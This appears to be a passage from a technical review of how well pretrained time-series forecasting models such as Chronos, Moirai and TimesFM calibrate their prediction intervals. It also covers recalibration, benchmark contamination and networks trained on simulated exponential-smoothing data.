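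The models form their distributions in different ways, which *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts into four groups:

- The early versions of Moirai output the parameters of a mixture of standard distributions.
- The original Chronos divides the range of values into 4,096 bins and predicts the probability of each bin, one step at a time.
- Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM, TiRex and Moirai 2.0 output a fixed set of quantiles and train on pinball loss or a variant of it.
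- Sundial generates complete random paths, and the program counts how many fall below each value.

The quantile models learn their bounds much as Smyl's interval networks did. They differ from ES-RNN mainly in the amount and variety of their training data and in having no parameters fitted to the series being forecast.

### How well the pretrained models are calibrated

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong on six data sets ranging from blood glucose to patent filings. They compared these models with ARIMA and N-BEATS, both fitted to each data set. They measured the same kind of calibration error as the AQ-ESRNN study, averaged over nine quantile levels from 10% to 90%.

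The pretrained models' calibration errors were mostly around five percentage points or less, and on several data sets they stayed that low even 64 steps ahead. The patent data was the only data set on which all the models were poorly calibrated. ARIMA and N-BEATS had larger errors, usually because their intervals were too wide. On the glucose data, a score based on pinball loss would have ranked ARIMA as the best calibrated model, because that score also improves when point forecasts are more accurate.

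If the forecasts are normal and correctly centred but too narrow, an average error of five points means that an 80% interval covers only about 65% of outcomes and a 95% interval only about 85%. The nine levels leave out the tails, which determine the 95% intervals scored in M4.

Adler and colleagues tested whether the form of the distribution matters by keeping the pretrained networks and training new output layers for them. Quantiles, a Student t-distribution and a mixture of distributions were about equally well calibrated. Normal distributions did worse, with intervals that were too wide at levels from 20% to 80%. Such intervals are expected when a normal distribution matches the variance of heavy-tailed errors, and this result counts against the version of DeepAR's method that uses a normal distribution.

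The 2026 study covers 14 pretrained models and 55 data configurations, several of them from M4. Its results table uses the same nine levels but reports the error calculated in three ways. The table below gives the errors for seven of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | All steps together | Each step separately | By step and forecast value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
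| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

Pooling all steps lets errors in opposite directions at different horizons cancel. The last column also separates forecasts by predicted value, so errors on high forecasts cannot cancel errors on low ones. Estimation noise accounts for about two points of that column.

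Adler and colleagues concluded that pretrained models are well calibrated, while *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reports widespread miscalibration. Their measurements differ much less than their conclusions. In the later study too, TiRex and Chronos-Bolt have pooled errors of about five points, and the larger errors come from stricter calculations and from weaker models such as Sundial.

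Pretrained forecasters vary widely in how often their prediction intervals contain the outcome. Sundial's 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes on average. Chronos-2's 90% intervals covered 77% of outcomes on daily traffic data from Seattle, which was worse than its average. Its 5% and 95% quantiles were off by an average of 3.3 and 2.9 percentage points, which implies that its 90% intervals covered at least about 84% of outcomes on average. The same calculation gives a lower limit of about 66% for a small version of the original Chronos.

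On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, a small version of Moirai had a coverage error of only 0.8 points when pooled across hours, but its errors at particular hours reached 38 points. Published coverage for ES-RNN is also averaged over the forecast horizon, so it could hide similar errors.

On M4's quarterly series, another version of Moirai had a pooled error of 1.6 points. Outcomes fell below the forecast 10% quantile in 12% of cases among the fifth with the highest forecasts for that quantile, and in 6% among the fifth with the lowest. These figures cannot be used to rank Moirai against ES-RNN, because ES-RNN's published coverage on quarterly series is for a different level and uses a different measure.

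### Correcting the quantiles

The study also tried to correct the forecasts using the earliest 20% of the forecast windows. Its main method, isotonic recalibration, changes the level assigned to each quantile. If 15% of past values fell below the forecast 10% quantile, the method treats that quantile as the 15% quantile in later forecasts. For Chronos-2 on the daily traffic data, this raised the coverage of the 90% intervals from 77% to 91%.

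Across all models, recalibration reduced the pooled error by 37%, but reduced the error at individual steps by only 19%. A single correction shifts the quantiles for every step in the same direction. If intervals are too narrow at short horizons and too wide at long ones, improving one group makes the other worse. A conformal adjustment that pools all horizons would have the same weakness. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that pretrained models don't need any of the user's data for training, which leaves more for calibration.

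Some models can forecast only a limited number of steps at a time. The simplest way to reach a longer horizon is to add the median forecasts to the history as if they were real observations, then forecast again. If a model forecasts a random walk 16 steps at a time this way, its interval at step 17 reflects only one step of noise and is about a quarter as wide as it should be. Adler and colleagues tested two methods that carry the uncertainty forward. One runs a separate continuation for each quantile, and the other draws random paths, as DeepAR does. Both gave intervals that were too narrow, but random paths did better, and so did models that forecast more steps at a time.

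Neither calibration study included ES-RNN, ETS or DeepAR, and the 2026 study tested only pretrained models. The two studies therefore provide no direct evidence on whether a pretrained model's intervals are better or worse than a hybrid's.

### Test data in the pretraining collection

Another problem with comparing a pretrained model with ES-RNN on M4 is that the model's pretraining data may already include the values it is supposed to forecast, because developers gather those data from the same public archives that benchmarks draw on. In the 2026 calibration study, "zero-shot" means only that nobody fine-tuned the models on the test data sets, so pretraining may still have included them.

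Some data sets used for evaluation also appear in models' pretraining data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) found an hourly traffic data set that appears both in TimesFM's pretraining data and in a benchmark used to evaluate it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that one of their six data sets, on retail sales, was in the training data of Moirai 2.0 and YingLong.

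The effect of such leaks can be small. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared Chronos's forecasts for rain gauges in its training files with its forecasts for gauges in the same network that were not in those files. The gauges in the files were harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, they put an upper limit of 5.2% on the advantage from training on the data, measured on the model's training loss. They estimate that each day of these records appeared only about once in pretraining. When they planted exact copies of series in further training, five models showed a detectable benefit only after 8 to 80 exposures, and a small Moirai model showed no detectable benefit after 320.

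Other leaks had larger effects. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Moirai, retrained without a benchmark's training data, did worse on most of the affected data sets. In another experiment, training a small network on related series from the same period changed its error by about 12% on average. None of these experiments measured interval coverage.

M4's test values have been public since 2018, so anyone who tests a pretrained model on them should first check whether its training data included them. Smyl submitted ES-RNN's forecasts before the values were released, although the network may have learned something about some series' test periods from other series that ended later. Testing on data recorded after a model's release would avoid this problem, but Yang and colleagues found that recent rainfall was easier to forecast for reasons unrelated to training. A fair test would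 run ES-RNN and the pretrained model on the same new series, so that any change in difficulty affects both.

### Networks trained on simulated smoothing data

Smoothing equations can also generate a network's training data. In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) draw random parameters for an exponential smoothing model, simulate series from it, and train a network to forecast them. The network learns smoothing only from these simulated series, and then forecasts a real series directly, without estimating smoothing coefficients.

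On series that follow an exponential smoothing (ETS) model, a neural network trained on simulated series forecast more accurately than ETS fitted by maximum likelihood, the usual method. Maximum likelihood works best on long series, while the network can learn from millions of short simulated ones how to avoid overreacting to noise. On the real series of the first M competition, a network trained this way had the lowest median error among 21 entrants, although its training included no real data.

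Simulation also allows training for coverage under specific conditions. A real series has only one history, so nobody can observe how often an interval would miss if the same process ran again. A program can simulate hundreds of series from one set of parameters, count the misses, and penalize the network whenever coverage for that set differs from the nominal level. Montero-Manso and Scharth applied this to autoregressive models, which predict each value from a weighted sum of past ones, and got coverage much closer to the nominal level for each set of parameters than standard methods did.

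Their main results for exponential smoothing concern forecast accuracy. The same training could in principle produce smoothing intervals that are reliable for both volatile and calm series. ES-RNN's average coverage in M4 cannot show whether its intervals are reliable for both. The reliability of the smoothing intervals would still depend on how closely the simulation resembled reality. If it contained no shocks like the rare large ones in M4's yearly series, the network would learn intervals that are too narrow for them.
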